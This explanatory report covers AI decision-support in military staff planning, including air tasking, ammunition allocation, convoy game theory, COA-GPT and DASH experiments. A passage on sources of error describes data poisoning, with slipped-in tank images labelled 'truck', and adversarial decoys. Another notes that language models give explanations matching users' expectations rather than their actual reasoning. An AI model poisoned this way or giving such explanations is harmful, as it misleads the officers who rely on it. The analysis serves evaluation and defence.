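# AI planning and command-support systems in large military operations, and their reliability against an adapting adversary

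## How a military headquarters plans, and what AI systems do in it

A military decision-support system is software that gathers data, presents a picture of the situation and offers options, while a person formally decides. Headquarters have used computers for weather, supply and battle modelling for decades. Over the past ten years, advances in machine learning have let software do more kinds of staff work, from spotting vehicles in satellite images to drafting orders. The United States, China, Ukraine and Israel have fielded or experimented with such systems. Interest is especially strong at the operational level, between single engagements and national strategy, where headquarters plan campaigns across a whole theatre.

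The record of the older tools gives some reason for caution. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that developers have adequately validated very few tactical or operational models other than those based on physics. A missile's flight follows known laws, and predictions about it can be checked on a test range. Predictions about a campaign have no such laws to rest on and can't be tested that way. Commanders still received the models as aids to thought.

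### Why a commander needs a staff

The commander of a large operation has to know how many units there are, where they are, what condition they are in and how they are supplied, and has to know the same about an enemy who hides it. Terrain, weather, slow reporting and politics affect all of this, and everything keeps changing. The old term "fog of war" suggests too little information, though a modern headquarters also has too much. Air operations give an idea of the scale. In US doctrine, the air tasking cycle takes 72 hours to turn guidance into one day's orders for aircraft, and it routinely covers hundreds of targets. Each target needs aircraft, weapons, crews, radio frequencies and tankers for refuelling, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

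A staff divides this work by subject. *Joint Task Force Headquarters*, a US doctrine manual for temporary commands that combine several services, lists directorates for intelligence, which supplies information and analysis; operations, which helps the commander direct and control the fighting; logistics, which covers supply, maintenance and transport; and plans. Planners for fires, the military term for artillery, missile and air strikes, have no primary directorate of their own in that list. In a US Army division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more, they sit in the planning cell with colleagues from intelligence, manoeuvre and supply.

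The staff also divides its work by time. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a US Army paper on large-scale combat operations, describes one cell that controls the current fight, a second that prepares the next one, and a third that plans what follows. Its example is the US 9th Infantry Division in June 1944, which within about ten days arrived in Normandy, passed through another division's lines, crossed the river Douve and attacked the port of Cherbourg. Under today's organisation, the first cell would have run the passage through the lines while the second finished the orders for the river crossing and the third planned the attacks further west.

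Adding people does not necessarily speed up planning. The army authorises more than 580 people for the headquarters staff of some divisions, but the plans cell has only nine posts and the cell for the next fight has five. Harrell complains that the specialists who should support these cells tend to stay in their own sections. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) that Napoleon would still recognise the structure of a modern staff, and that armies have responded to each new flow of information by enlarging the staff, with diminishing returns. Large command posts also give off radio emissions that an enemy can use to locate and shell them, as happened to Russian headquarters in Ukraine.

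### The planning sequence

US Army divisions follow a fixed series of planning steps called the military decision-making process, and other forces use close variants. The process starts with guidance. A higher headquarters sets the mission, such as getting a division across a river and holding the far bank. The commander adds the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired end state that every plan must serve. If the crossing site turns out to be impassable, subordinates who know the intent can work out what to do instead.

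The staff then analyses the mission to work out what the order requires, which forces and supplies are available, what the enemy could do, and how much time there is. Some of this is fact and some is assumption, such as that the river is low enough to bridge, and reconnaissance has to check the assumptions.

Next the planners draw up several courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans stating which units do what, where, when and with which resources. One might send the whole division across in the north, while another might call for a feint there and a crossing further south. Officers wargame each COA, playing it through in steps while somebody plays the enemy's responses. The staff then compares the COAs on the commander's criteria, such as speed, expected losses or risk, and the commander chooses one.

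Staffs often skip the wargame, the step in which they work out how the enemy would respond to a plan. Army observers at training exercises typically see divisions go straight from developing a course of action to selecting targets, or combine development and analysis in a single meeting. Harrell argues that combining them cannot work because the analysis needs a finished course of action to examine.

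The headquarters turns the chosen plan into orders. A warning order lets subordinate units start preparing early, the full order follows, and shorter "fragmentary" orders change it later. The plan becomes more detailed as the date approaches. The plans cell works out which effects each brigade needs on which day, and the cell for the next fight refines that into blocks of two or four hours.

During the fighting, the staff compares conditions on the ground with the end state it set for the current phase. It reports the result to the planners, because the next phase begins from wherever the current one ends. The staff therefore expects to revise its plans. A well-manned plans cell needs about two days for the whole planning sequence, and Harrell thinks it unrealistic to complete the sequence every day, especially for more than one course of action. Software that shortened the sequence could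 give the staff time to examine alternatives it now drops.

### What a decision-support system does

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of an AI decision-support system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define one by six functions, which are useful because each corresponds to work that a staff otherwise does by hand.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in many kinds of report and links them in one continuously updated store | Joins satellite images, weather reports and unit positions |
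| Generate | Produces information suited to one user's role | Shows a logistics planner which units are likeliest to run short of ammunition, and how to resupply them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A watch officer sets up a screen for the tasks of that post |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Sends target data and a fire order to an artillery unit once a person approves |
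| Share | Gives other authorised users a common picture | Removes details that a recipient has no clearance to see |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Reads the status of guns from the artillery's own control system, so that nobody retypes it |

Everything in the table depends on the data layer, the shared store that puts reports from many sensors and units into one format for all applications. It is hard to build because much of what a US headquarters needs to know about its own forces sits in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined two planning tasks and judged access to data a bigger obstacle in them than writing the software.

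The "automate" row covers more than "support" usually means. In the Maven Smart System, the best-known US example, software passes an order on as soon as a person approves it, so the approval may be the last chance to stop a mistake.

### Classifiers, optimisers and language models

"AI" in a product description can mean any of several techniques, often sold together, and they go wrong in different ways.

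An image classifier labels pictures. Its developers adjust the model until its labels match those that people have already given to many images (tank, truck, empty field). For a new image, it returns a label, usually with a confidence score. In principle, a person can check the label by taking a closer look. The score is less helpful than it seems because classifiers sometimes give a wrong label with high confidence.

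An optimiser searches for the best way to assign limited resources under stated rules. The user supplies the tasks, the available aircraft or trucks, the constraints and a measure of how good a result is. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to send twenty aircraft to twenty targets, one to each, which is far too many to compare by hand. Good algorithms avoid trying them all. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the allocation of aircraft to the scheduling that parcel companies do every day, with bases as warehouses and targets as delivery addresses. They acknowledge, when discussing ground transport, that the comparison is limited because UPS does not deliver in contested territory. An optimiser need not learn from past examples. It solves the problem as stated, so if the stated fuel stocks are wrong, the schedule will be wrong too.

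A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on text, that can summarise, answer questions and draft plans. It produces likely continuations of the text it receives, and fluent output is not evidence of accuracy. Probasco and colleagues warn that these models produce false statements in confident language. The models can also produce explanations that match the user's expectations rather than how the model reached its answer. Experiments have found that such explanations make people more willing to accept bad recommendations.

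Analysts disagree about how much staff work to give language models. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer call for software agents built on these models throughout the headquarters, reading doctrine, drafting plans and generating courses of action. Their team compared three staff designs on scenarios of a Chinese blockade, missile campaign and landing against Taiwan. They judged the best to be an "adaptive" one, in which people and agents continually revise a set of options for the commander. This was a design study by advocates of the idea, one of whom works for Scale AI, which sells language-model software to the military. It shows little about how such a staff would perform against a real opponent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would confine language models to narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of an order for release to allies. A clear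 advantage of narrow jobs is that a tester can write down in advance what a correct output looks like.

### Four sources of error

Bad or missing data is the simplest problem, and it can arise without any enemy action. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco imagine a target that requires four missiles of a particular type. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles. Unless the pilots' qualifications are in the data layer, the software cannot determine whether either pilot may fire that weapon. Data can also be uneven. A unit with poor communications may misreport its position, while a single busy sensor may supply too much of the data from one small area.

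Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. It can cause failures that nobody intends. In the standard military example, a classifier trained to find tanks in winter or European scenes has to find them in a desert. The same problem arises when training images are sharp and wartime images are blurred. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings from overhead. A model trained on Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

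An enemy can also deliberately manipulate a system by distorting its inputs with decoys, camouflage or false radio signals. Another method is data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later errs in a way the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might slip pictures of tanks with a particular painted mark, labeled "truck", into the training data, in the hope that the trained classifier will overlook any tank with that mark.

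An adaptive adversary is an opponent who observes how a system behaves and changes tactics to make it fail. The system can fail this way even when all its data is correct. For example, an optimiser with accurate maps and correct arithmetic might always send supply convoys by the quickest covered road. After watching for a week, the enemy can work out where to lay an ambush.

Rock, paper, scissors shows how an opponent can exploit a program's habits. Suppose a program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against opponents who choose at random, it breaks even over the long run, so its record looks sound. An opponent who notices the habit can play paper every time, winning half the games, losing a quarter and drawing the rest, even though the program has not changed. Probasco and colleagues use the same game to make the related point that some of the uncertainty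 in a question such as where the enemy will move next cannot be removed by any amount of data.

High accuracy on past data is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand manipulation or adaptation. An accuracy figure is an average over the cases in a test. If a classifier labels 98 of 100 test images correctly, one can expect an error rate of around 2 per cent on new images, provided that they come from the same mix. An enemy who wants to hide can change that mix by looking for the inputs the classifier is most likely to get wrong. Suppose that both errors involved vehicles under one kind of netting. Once the enemy finds this out and covers every vehicle with it, the error rate could climb towards 100 per cent. Poisoning may not lower the accuracy figure, because the test images may not include the painted mark. Similarly, a planning tool's good record reflects its performance against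 opponents who had not yet studied it.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) accepts past accuracy as a reason to trust classifiers, because operators can check a label and retrain the model. He rejects it as a reason to trust plans or forecasts of enemy intent. A failed plan may still have been the best one available, a successful one may have rested on a chance correlation, and contact with the enemy changes the information on which the plan was based. He wants commanders to judge in every cycle whether people and software together notice such changes and revise their view. Pfaff seems right about plans but is too generous to classifiers wherever the enemy controls what is in the picture. A tank hidden under a net still has a correct label, but the classifier's past accuracy does not help anyone find it.

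Armed forces can look for these faults in advance. Test and evaluation is the formal process of establishing that a system works under the conditions of its intended use, which for a command system include an enemy. A red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, can act as that enemy. Its findings can support an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use. These methods are poorly suited to general-purpose assistants. Probasco and colleagues describe product demonstrations in which one chat interface identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends commands to a vehicle, and they expect operators to use such a tool for tasks it has not been tested on.

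The officer who approves the output has to catch the errors that testing misses. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to defer to the software even when their own judgement differs.

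## Planning as optimisation in air tasking and ammunition resupply

US doctrine fixes the steps, documents and deadlines of the air tasking cycle, so it is possible to identify fairly exactly which parts of the work a program could do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco have tried to do this for air tasking and for supplying artillery with ammunition. The two systems they propose do not exist yet, although some of the parts may be in development.

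### The air tasking cycle

The cycle counts down to the start of a 24-hour flying day. Its stages overlap, and the hours in the table are notional. The last column gives Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's view of what software could do.

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Product | Possible role for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Air operations directive, which turns the commander's guidance into tasks | Outside their study |
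| Target development | 60 to 36 | A single prioritised target list | Replace spreadsheets and slides with one shared store |
| Weaponeering | 48 to 18, together with allocation | A choice of weapons and aircraft for each target | Collect the information that human planners need |
| Allocation | 48 to 18, together with weaponeering | Master air attack plan, due at hour 24 | Compute the plan for people to review |
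| Order production | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order, airspace order and special instructions | Write the documents |
| Execution | 0 onwards, for 24 hours | The flights themselves | Outside their study |
| Assessment | During and after the flights | Damage reports, which feed the next target list | Outside their study |

Target development is slow partly because planners at different headquarters keep separate copies of the target list in spreadsheets and slides. Security rules or poor connections often stop them from editing one master copy. A planner with last night's version may not know that a target has since moved to the no-strike list. A shared store would remove much of the work of reconciling these copies, without needing a sophisticated algorithm.

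Weaponeering means working out which weapons, and how many, will have the desired effect. Putting a building out of use temporarily takes a different weapon from destroying what is inside it. Nobody knows three days ahead exactly which aircraft will be serviceable, so squadrons promise a set number of sorties (flights by single aircraft) with a general-purpose load, and planners contact the squadron when a target needs something unusual. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software could do this job reliably.

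They are much more confident about allocation, which matches aircraft, escorts, jammers and tankers to all the missions at once. A program could compute an allocation in minutes, and with human review the stage might take a few hours instead of the present 12 to 18. The order that follows should be even easier to automate, because it adds callsigns, radio frequencies and refuelling times in a rigid format. They count 60 of the 72 hours as time that could be shortened, but some of the stages in that total overlap. The work runs from hour 60 to hour 12, which is 48 hours, and the squadrons then have 12 hours to plan their own flights.

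The timeline dates from the Vietnam War, and joint doctrine reaffirmed it in 2018, as did an Air Force manual in 2024. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute its persistence to the complexity of the planning and the limits of the tools. The timeline becomes a problem when priorities change. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, one of the two watched General Tommy Franks, the US commander, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to strike a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. A few aircraft stand on alert for unexpected targets, but far too few to strike that many. Adding a target after the list closes at hour 36 means taking aircraft from another mission, which disrupts the plans for that mission's escorts and tankers, and then for the other missions that share those tankers.

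A shortage of people adds to the delay. *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process* (Conner, Lambertson and Roberson, 2005) models a headquarters that launches 600 sorties a day. Work on a new order starts every 24 hours, and up to five orders are in progress at once. The model treats the headquarters as a factory in which each team waits for the previous team's product, so a late directive at the start tends to delay everything after it. Even with every post filled and all the software working, the teams that write the attack plan and the final order needed twice their allotted staff at peak times. The task durations were notional, so the doubling is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that software that speeds up one stage could just move the queue to the next.

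Much recent air combat has taken place outside the regular air tasking cycle. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe et al., 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, reports that 20 to 40 per cent of sorties in the 1991 Gulf War changed between conception and execution. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 79 per cent of the aim points that aircraft struck were hit during close air support or "kill-box" missions, in which crews attack what they find in an assigned area. Staffs did the replanning by hand, which the RAND team thought would probably be infeasible against an opponent of similar strength, with aircraft scarce and control of the air in doubt. On this view, fast planning software is most useful for revising existing plans.

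The Air Force has been slow to get such software. In 2016 it cancelled a programme to modernise its air operations centres. Ten years later, Defense Daily's *Air Force Mulls Draft Solicitation On Future Air Operations Center Weapon System* described plans to ask industry for an AI-equipped successor to the system that now drafts the orders.

### Ammunition resupply

Guns that receive targets faster also run out of shells sooner. The US Army resupplies them in four steps. First, the staff forecasts demand from the planned targets and the pace of the fighting. Each firing unit then reports what ammunition it holds, has fired and expects to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Third, the staff checks the figures, finds out what the depots hold and writes an ammunition order. Finally, it assigns trucks, drivers and routes, and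 agrees the plan with the supply points, the receiving units and the commanders whose ground the convoys will cross. Most of the coordination happens by voice, email and chat.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would build the whole process into the Maven Smart System, which already holds the targets needed for the forecast. With digital reports from the guns and depots, the software could continuously update a draft order for an officer to check and release. With a live map of roads and threats, it could also propose a delivery plan in minutes. Staffs could use the time saved to react faster or compare more alternatives.

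### The allocation problem

Both cases contain the same mathematical problem, in which a planner has to assign limited carriers to jobs and put the jobs in order. For air tasking, the objective is to choose the set of missions with the greatest total value:

maximise the sum, over all candidate missions m, of v(m) × y(m)

Here v(m) is the value that the staff gives to mission m, and y(m) is 1 if the plan includes the mission and 0 if it does not. The planner also chooses x(a, c, m), which is 1 if aircraft a flies mission m with crew c and 0 otherwise, and a start time for each mission. These are the decision variables. Four constraints limit them:

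- **Aircraft.** If mission m needs n(m) aircraft, then the values of x(a, c, m) for that mission must add up to n(m) × y(m). The mission gets all its aircraft or does not fly.
- **Qualified crews.** x(a, c, m) can't exceed q(c, m), which is 1 if crew c is qualified for the mission and its weapon, and 0 if not.
- **Fuel.** If mission m takes f(m) tonnes of fuel from tankers, then the sum of f(m) × y(m) can't exceed what the tankers carry.
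- **Time.** Every mission has to fit into the 24 hours, and no aircraft or crew can fly two missions that overlap, counting the time on the ground between them.

Ammunition resupply can be planned the same way, with deliveries in place of missions, trucks in place of aircraft and drivers in place of crews. The value of a delivery reflects how badly a battery needs the shells, and each delivery must start early enough to arrive before the battery runs out.

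A solver takes the values v(m) as given, so someone must first decide how many bridges a radar is worth. If those values are wrong, the best plan for them may be a poor one. The problem also covers only a single day, so it gives no value to saving a missile for the next. Companies have begun to offer tools that plan over longer periods. Terrill (2026), in *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count*, reports that Smack Technologies is developing one to help commanders sequence strikes over time. That description comes from the firm's chief executive and is not evidence of how well the tool works.

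### Missing data on one's own forces

The formula also shows why Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call data on friendly forces the main obstacle. In their example, nobody has recorded whether a squadron's pilots may fire the missile that a target requires, so q(c, m) is blank. A program that reads the blank as 0 may leave capable pilots on the ground. If it reads the blank as 1, it may order a mission that nobody in the squadron can fly. Someone has to contact the squadron to find out, which is the manual coordination that the software was supposed to replace.

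Besides qualifications, planners ask at the last minute about many other things, such as whether extra fuel tanks are available for a group of aircraft, or which missiles a ship can still fire after half its launch cells have failed. The squadrons, ground crews, depots and transport companies that hold this information treat it as local paperwork. They also have reason to keep it to themselves, because outsiders might misread the figures or find mistakes.

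A Pentagon review called for common data standards twenty years ago. Since then the US military has become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its units, but has made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, trucks, spare parts and crews. In January 2026 the defence secretary ordered the services to publish catalogues of their data. RAND's *Developing a Concept of Operations for Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021) also put the "grunt work" of tagging, storing and moving data ahead of any use of AI.

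The diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on interviews, documents and experience, because nobody has built either system and measured what delayed it. Solving the problem would also create a security risk, since an enemy would have good reason to try to read or alter a single data store that lists every shortage in the force.

### RAND's experiment with an attack plan

Walsh and colleagues had already tested the allocation step on a small problem with 50 candidate missions, 20 aircraft of five types, four tankers and eight bases. They compared a "greedy" rule with a commercial exact solver. The greedy rule took the missions in order of importance and scheduled each one if it could. The exact solver searches for the best complete plan and can show how far its current plan might be from the best possible one.

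The greedy rule took two seconds and came within 17 per cent of the best possible value. The exact solver needed about ten minutes to overtake it and was within 2 per cent after ten hours. On 100 smaller problems with ten missions each, the solver always found the best plan and the greedy rule found it 46 per cent of the time. The run times come from an ordinary computer and software from around 2020, so they are out of date, but the trade-off between a quick plan and a better one remains. The team suggested starting the solver from the greedy plan, so that staff have a usable plan at once and it improves for as long as they can wait. On the team's own suitability scale, this hybrid scored 200, the greedy rule 199 and the solver 176, though a one-point lead doesn't mean much on a scale built from expert ratings.

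Each tanker flight served 2.6 missions in the greedy plan and 7.5 in the solver's plan, because the solver grouped missions in the same region so that they could share a tanker. The RAND team counted this as a saving, but it also means that losing one tanker would disrupt nearly three times as many missions, and an enemy who worked out the pattern would know to target the tankers. The solver's objective included no penalty for this vulnerability.

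In another test, the researchers allowed for unreliable communications by penalising missions that drew aircraft from several bases. The average number of bases per mission fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and the total value of the plan did not fall. A large allocation problem can have many plans of equal or nearly equal value, so a staff may be able to choose a less fragile one with little or no loss of value.

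The model left out many practical constraints, assuming that every aircraft and tanker was available all day, that any tanker could refuel any aircraft, and that refuelling took no time. An extension that the team proposed represented the enemy as a risk score for each mission, based on how close it came to enemy defences. The planner could cap the total risk, solve for the most valuable plan, then raise the cap slightly and solve again to see how much value the extra risk added. But the scores stay fixed, even though an air-defence commander who sees where the aircraft fly can move the launchers.

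The wider study suggests why researchers had neglected this. RAND asked a panel of AI researchers which capabilities matter for ten features of difficult problems, such as time pressure and incomplete information. Walsh and colleagues report that the panel rated robustness, meaning reasonable output in unforeseen circumstances, as extremely important for nine of the ten features, and optimality for only one. The team also examined 30 programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and found that just over half had at least one measure of optimality, while a third had one of robustness.

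### Parcels and convoys

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco base their confidence about allocation on a comparison with parcel companies. They regard the military and commercial problems as mathematically the same, down to the rescheduling when an urgent package arrives. The comparison is fair for much of the work, since a parcel company also has too few vehicles, drivers with limited hours and plans that fail when a van breaks down. But a parcel company has live data on its vehicles, warehouses and staff that the Air Force lacks, and this difference is perhaps the most useful part of the comparison.

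Past experience may be less useful to a military planner than to a parcel company. If a road was clear on 90 per cent of mornings, it will probably be clear tomorrow, and sending a delivery van down it does not make anyone block it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to army research on finding routes off-road and under attack. A map of dangerous roads helps planners avoid the dangers already marked, but it does not show where the enemy will go after seeing which roads the convoys use.

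A small invented example shows how much this can matter. A convoy can take route A or route B, and the enemy has enough people to ambush only one. A is the better road, but an ambush there does more damage. The table gives the convoy's chance of getting through.

| | Enemy ambushes A | Enemy ambushes B |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes A | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Convoy takes B | 0.85 | 0.65 |

In the past, 90 per cent of ambushes were on route B and the rest were on route A. Route A's success rate is 0.45 with an ambush and 0.95 without one. An optimiser that uses the past ambush rates calculates an overall success rate of 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.90 for route A and only 0.67 for route B, so it picks A every time. Once the enemy notices and moves the ambush to A, the success rate falls to 0.45, half the forecast.

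The convoy commander could also draw lots, taking A with probability p. If the enemy ambushes A, the chance of success is 0.45p + 0.85(1 − p), or 0.85 − 0.40p. If the enemy ambushes B, it is 0.95p + 0.65(1 − p), or 0.65 + 0.30p. Raising p helps against an ambush on B but hurts against one on A, so the guaranteed chance of success is highest when the two are equal, at p = 2/7. The chance is then about 0.74 wherever the enemy waits. Knowing p does not help the enemy as long as each draw stays secret.

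Exploitability is how far a strategy's result against its best-informed opponent falls below the best result that can be guaranteed. It is about 0.29 (0.74 − 0.45) for always choosing A, about 0.09 for always choosing B, and zero for the 2/7 lottery. A success rate on past data does not measure exploitability, and by that rate always choosing A looks like the best of the three.

While the enemy keeps to the old pattern, the lottery succeeds 74 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for always choosing A. Over ten convoys, always choosing A does better if the enemy keeps to the old pattern for at least seven of them. The predictable plan may therefore be the right one against a slow or badly informed enemy. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B is a compromise. It guarantees a 65 per cent success rate, the same as always choosing B, but succeeds about 79 per cent of the time against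 the old pattern, compared with 67 per cent for B.

A lottery may also be hard to defend to the officer who approves the route, because it sends the convoy down B five times in seven, although nearly all the recorded ambushes happened there. An officer who overrules the draw whenever it picks B brings back the habit that the enemy was exploiting.

### Robust and game-theoretic planning

Robust planning uses a list of conditions that might occur instead of a single forecast. The planner finds each plan's worst result under those conditions and picks the plan whose worst result is best. In the convoy example, this means always taking B, which guarantees 0.65. This is the right answer if the enemy can watch the depot gate and set the ambush after the convoy has chosen its road, because drawing the road in secret then no longer hides it.

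It is difficult to decide which events a robust plan should guard against. Its guarantee does not cover any enemy action the planner leaves out, but if the planner includes every conceivable disaster, the safest plan may be to send nothing. Robust planning usually takes more computation than ordinary optimisation, since the solver has to find the worst case for each plan as well as the best plan. The extra work can be small if the uncertain quantities vary independently within fixed ranges, such as a travel time between two and three hours. It grows when the enemy can combine actions, for example by cutting a bridge and then shelling the detour.

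Game-theoretic planning treats the enemy as a second planner and allows both sides to randomise. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the convoy example, the convoy takes A two times in seven and the enemy ambushes A three times in seven. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees each side the best possible worst-case result, so its exploitability is zero.

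Security services already use the idea for smaller problems. Walsh and colleagues mention the US Coast Guard, which has used game theory to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. These methods produce a random timetable for a defender whose habits an attacker may have studied. They suit patrols well because a boat can easily change its route and hour. A headquarters might do the same with supply routes, strike times and the areas where tankers wait, particularly where several plans have about the same value.

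The game becomes much harder to solve computationally as it grows. Suppose that ten convoys each choose among four roads, while the enemy places three ambush teams on any of 40 stretches of road. The convoys have 4¹⁰ joint plans, or about a million, and the enemy has 9,880. The table of outcomes would have roughly ten billion cells, and each would need an estimate of how many convoys get through. In a real operation, both sides also act repeatedly and see only part of what the other is doing, so a complete strategy has to cover every possible sequence of reports.

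Solvers therefore avoid writing out the whole table. One common method starts with a few plans for each side and solves that small game. It then searches for each side's best reply to the solution, adds those replies to the game and repeats until the searches find nothing better. If a search misses the enemy's best reply, the plan looks less exploitable than it is. This happened with a Go program that could beat the strongest human players.

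The US military wants planners of this kind. G2Xchange lists a defence research topic for small businesses that calls for approximate Nash equilibria in operations with thousands of aircraft, ships and ground units. The software would learn by playing both sides in a simulator, run on one or a few ordinary workstations and have a usable plan ready whenever the staff stops it. It would have to plan better than human experts, and the main test would be whether it can beat experienced red teams. The listing gives requirements but no results.

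The topic also calls for a system that makes no prior assumptions about the enemy's tactics. Self-play can avoid assuming which of the available moves the enemy will prefer, but the simulator's programmers still decide which moves are available. If the enemy in the convoy example acquires drones that cover both roads and cut the chance of success to 0.60 on either, the lottery no longer guarantees 0.74, even though the algebra is correct. The guarantee also depends on the estimates in the table. If an ambush on A really leaves a 0.25 chance of getting through instead of 0.45, the 2/7 lottery guarantees only about 0.68.

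The guarantee holds even if the enemy has some aim other than stopping convoys. The result can't fall below the worst case in the table, as long as the table contains everything the enemy can do. A red team can help check this by looking for actions the planners left out. If the team thinks of the drones, the planners can add them as a third column and solve the game again before the enemy uses them.

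## Courses of action written by AI in COA-GPT and the DASH experiments

A course of action determines the list of missions that an allocation program starts from. The US Army and the US Air Force have both had software write courses of action and, unusually, have published some of the results. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, blame military secrecy and commercial interests for the shortage of public evaluations of complete systems.

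### How COA-GPT writes a plan

COA-GPT is an experimental planning assistant from the US Army Research Laboratory. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, built it on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from late 2023. They did not train the model on military examples. Instead they put what it needed to know into the prompt, and the work then went through six steps:

1. Standing instructions tell the model that it assists a military commander. They list the commands it may give to units and include short extracts from doctrine on forms of attack and defence, such as envelopment and area defence.
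2. The staff describes the mission and the terrain in ordinary sentences. In the published test, the mission was to cross a river from west to east by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The terrain description gave the coordinates of four bridges.
3. A data file lists every unit on both sides, with its type and position. A second version of the system also takes a map image.
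4. The model returns several courses of action. Each has a name, a short description of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. There are only two possible commands, which are to advance to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.
5. Software draws the plan as arrows on a map. An officer picks one plan and types the changes wanted, and the model rewrites it.
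6. Once the officer approves the plan, the program runs it several times in a simulator and reports a score and the losses on each side.

COA-GPT writes a first draft in seconds, and reaching an approved plan takes a few minutes. The simulation runs after approval, so revisions depend on what an officer notices on the map. Army doctrine, by contrast, puts the wargame before the commander's choice. Drafts arrive quickly enough that a staff could simulate every one before approval, but Goecks and Waytowich's procedure does not include this step.

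### The 2024 test in StarCraft II

The simulator was a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units, nine of them armoured, had to cross the river against 17 enemy units. The friendly side gained ten points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost ten points for each of its units that retreated across a bridge or was destroyed. The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times.

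COA-GPT's results were compared with published scores for reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error over many simulated battles. The best of these programs had trained on 112,000 battles. COA-GPT had trained on none, yet even without human feedback its text-only version scored higher on average than each of them. With feedback, the best version of COA-GPT came within 3.4 per cent of the mean score of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

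COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert and the learning programs could change their orders throughout the battle. The expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy ones.

The researchers wrote the feedback in advance and gave the same two instructions for every plan. The first sent both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The second assigned one bridge to the scout unit alone, divided the remaining ground forces into two groups and sent them towards the enemy's artillery. These instructions supplied a large part of each plan, so the higher scores show that the model could carry out an officer's idea, which is useful, but are weaker evidence that it could think of a good one itself.

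The enemy could not adapt. The game's standard AI moved its units to fixed defensive positions at the three main crossings, where they fired at anything within range. Its one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. COA-GPT also received the exact position of every enemy unit, which no real headquarters has. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge that the opposition was simplistic and list adding an enemy commander with intentions and strategies as future work.

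Scores also varied less after feedback, which COA-GPT counts as an improvement. The paper attributes the variation mostly to differences between the plans, because the game has so little randomness, so a narrower spread probably means that the plans had become more alike. A commander may welcome that consistency, but it may also help an enemy who has seen several of the plans predict the next one.

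The model behind that test is now several generations old. In July 2026 the army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the system lets leaders at several levels of command draw their intentions on a shared map, and lets researchers swap in a new AI model without rebuilding the rest. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, regards communicating intent to machines across a scattered team as a major scientific hurdle. The army says it aims to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Its announcement gives no measure of the plans' quality and no indication that an opposing force fought against them.

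### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has published more numbers, but for smaller problems. In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers normally have about two weeks to write a tool for one decision from an Air Force model of command and control. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the routine. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, first work through a scenario with their usual tools while the developers watch. The developers then write their software, test it in further simulations and revise it based on the battle managers' comments.

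A "course of action" in these experiments is much smaller than a division's plan. It might specify which aircraft attacks a target and with which weapon, and which tanker, jammer and intelligence aircraft support it. Crews make such decisions in minutes, so the results may not apply to a campaign plan that takes a staff several days to write.

| Experiment | Task for the software | Reported speed | Reported quality |
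|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Recommend what can be done about a target | About seven times faster than people | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons and aircraft to a target | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, against three in about 16 minutes | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Add the supporting forces, routes and timing | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97 per cent viable for the best tool, against 48 per cent for people |
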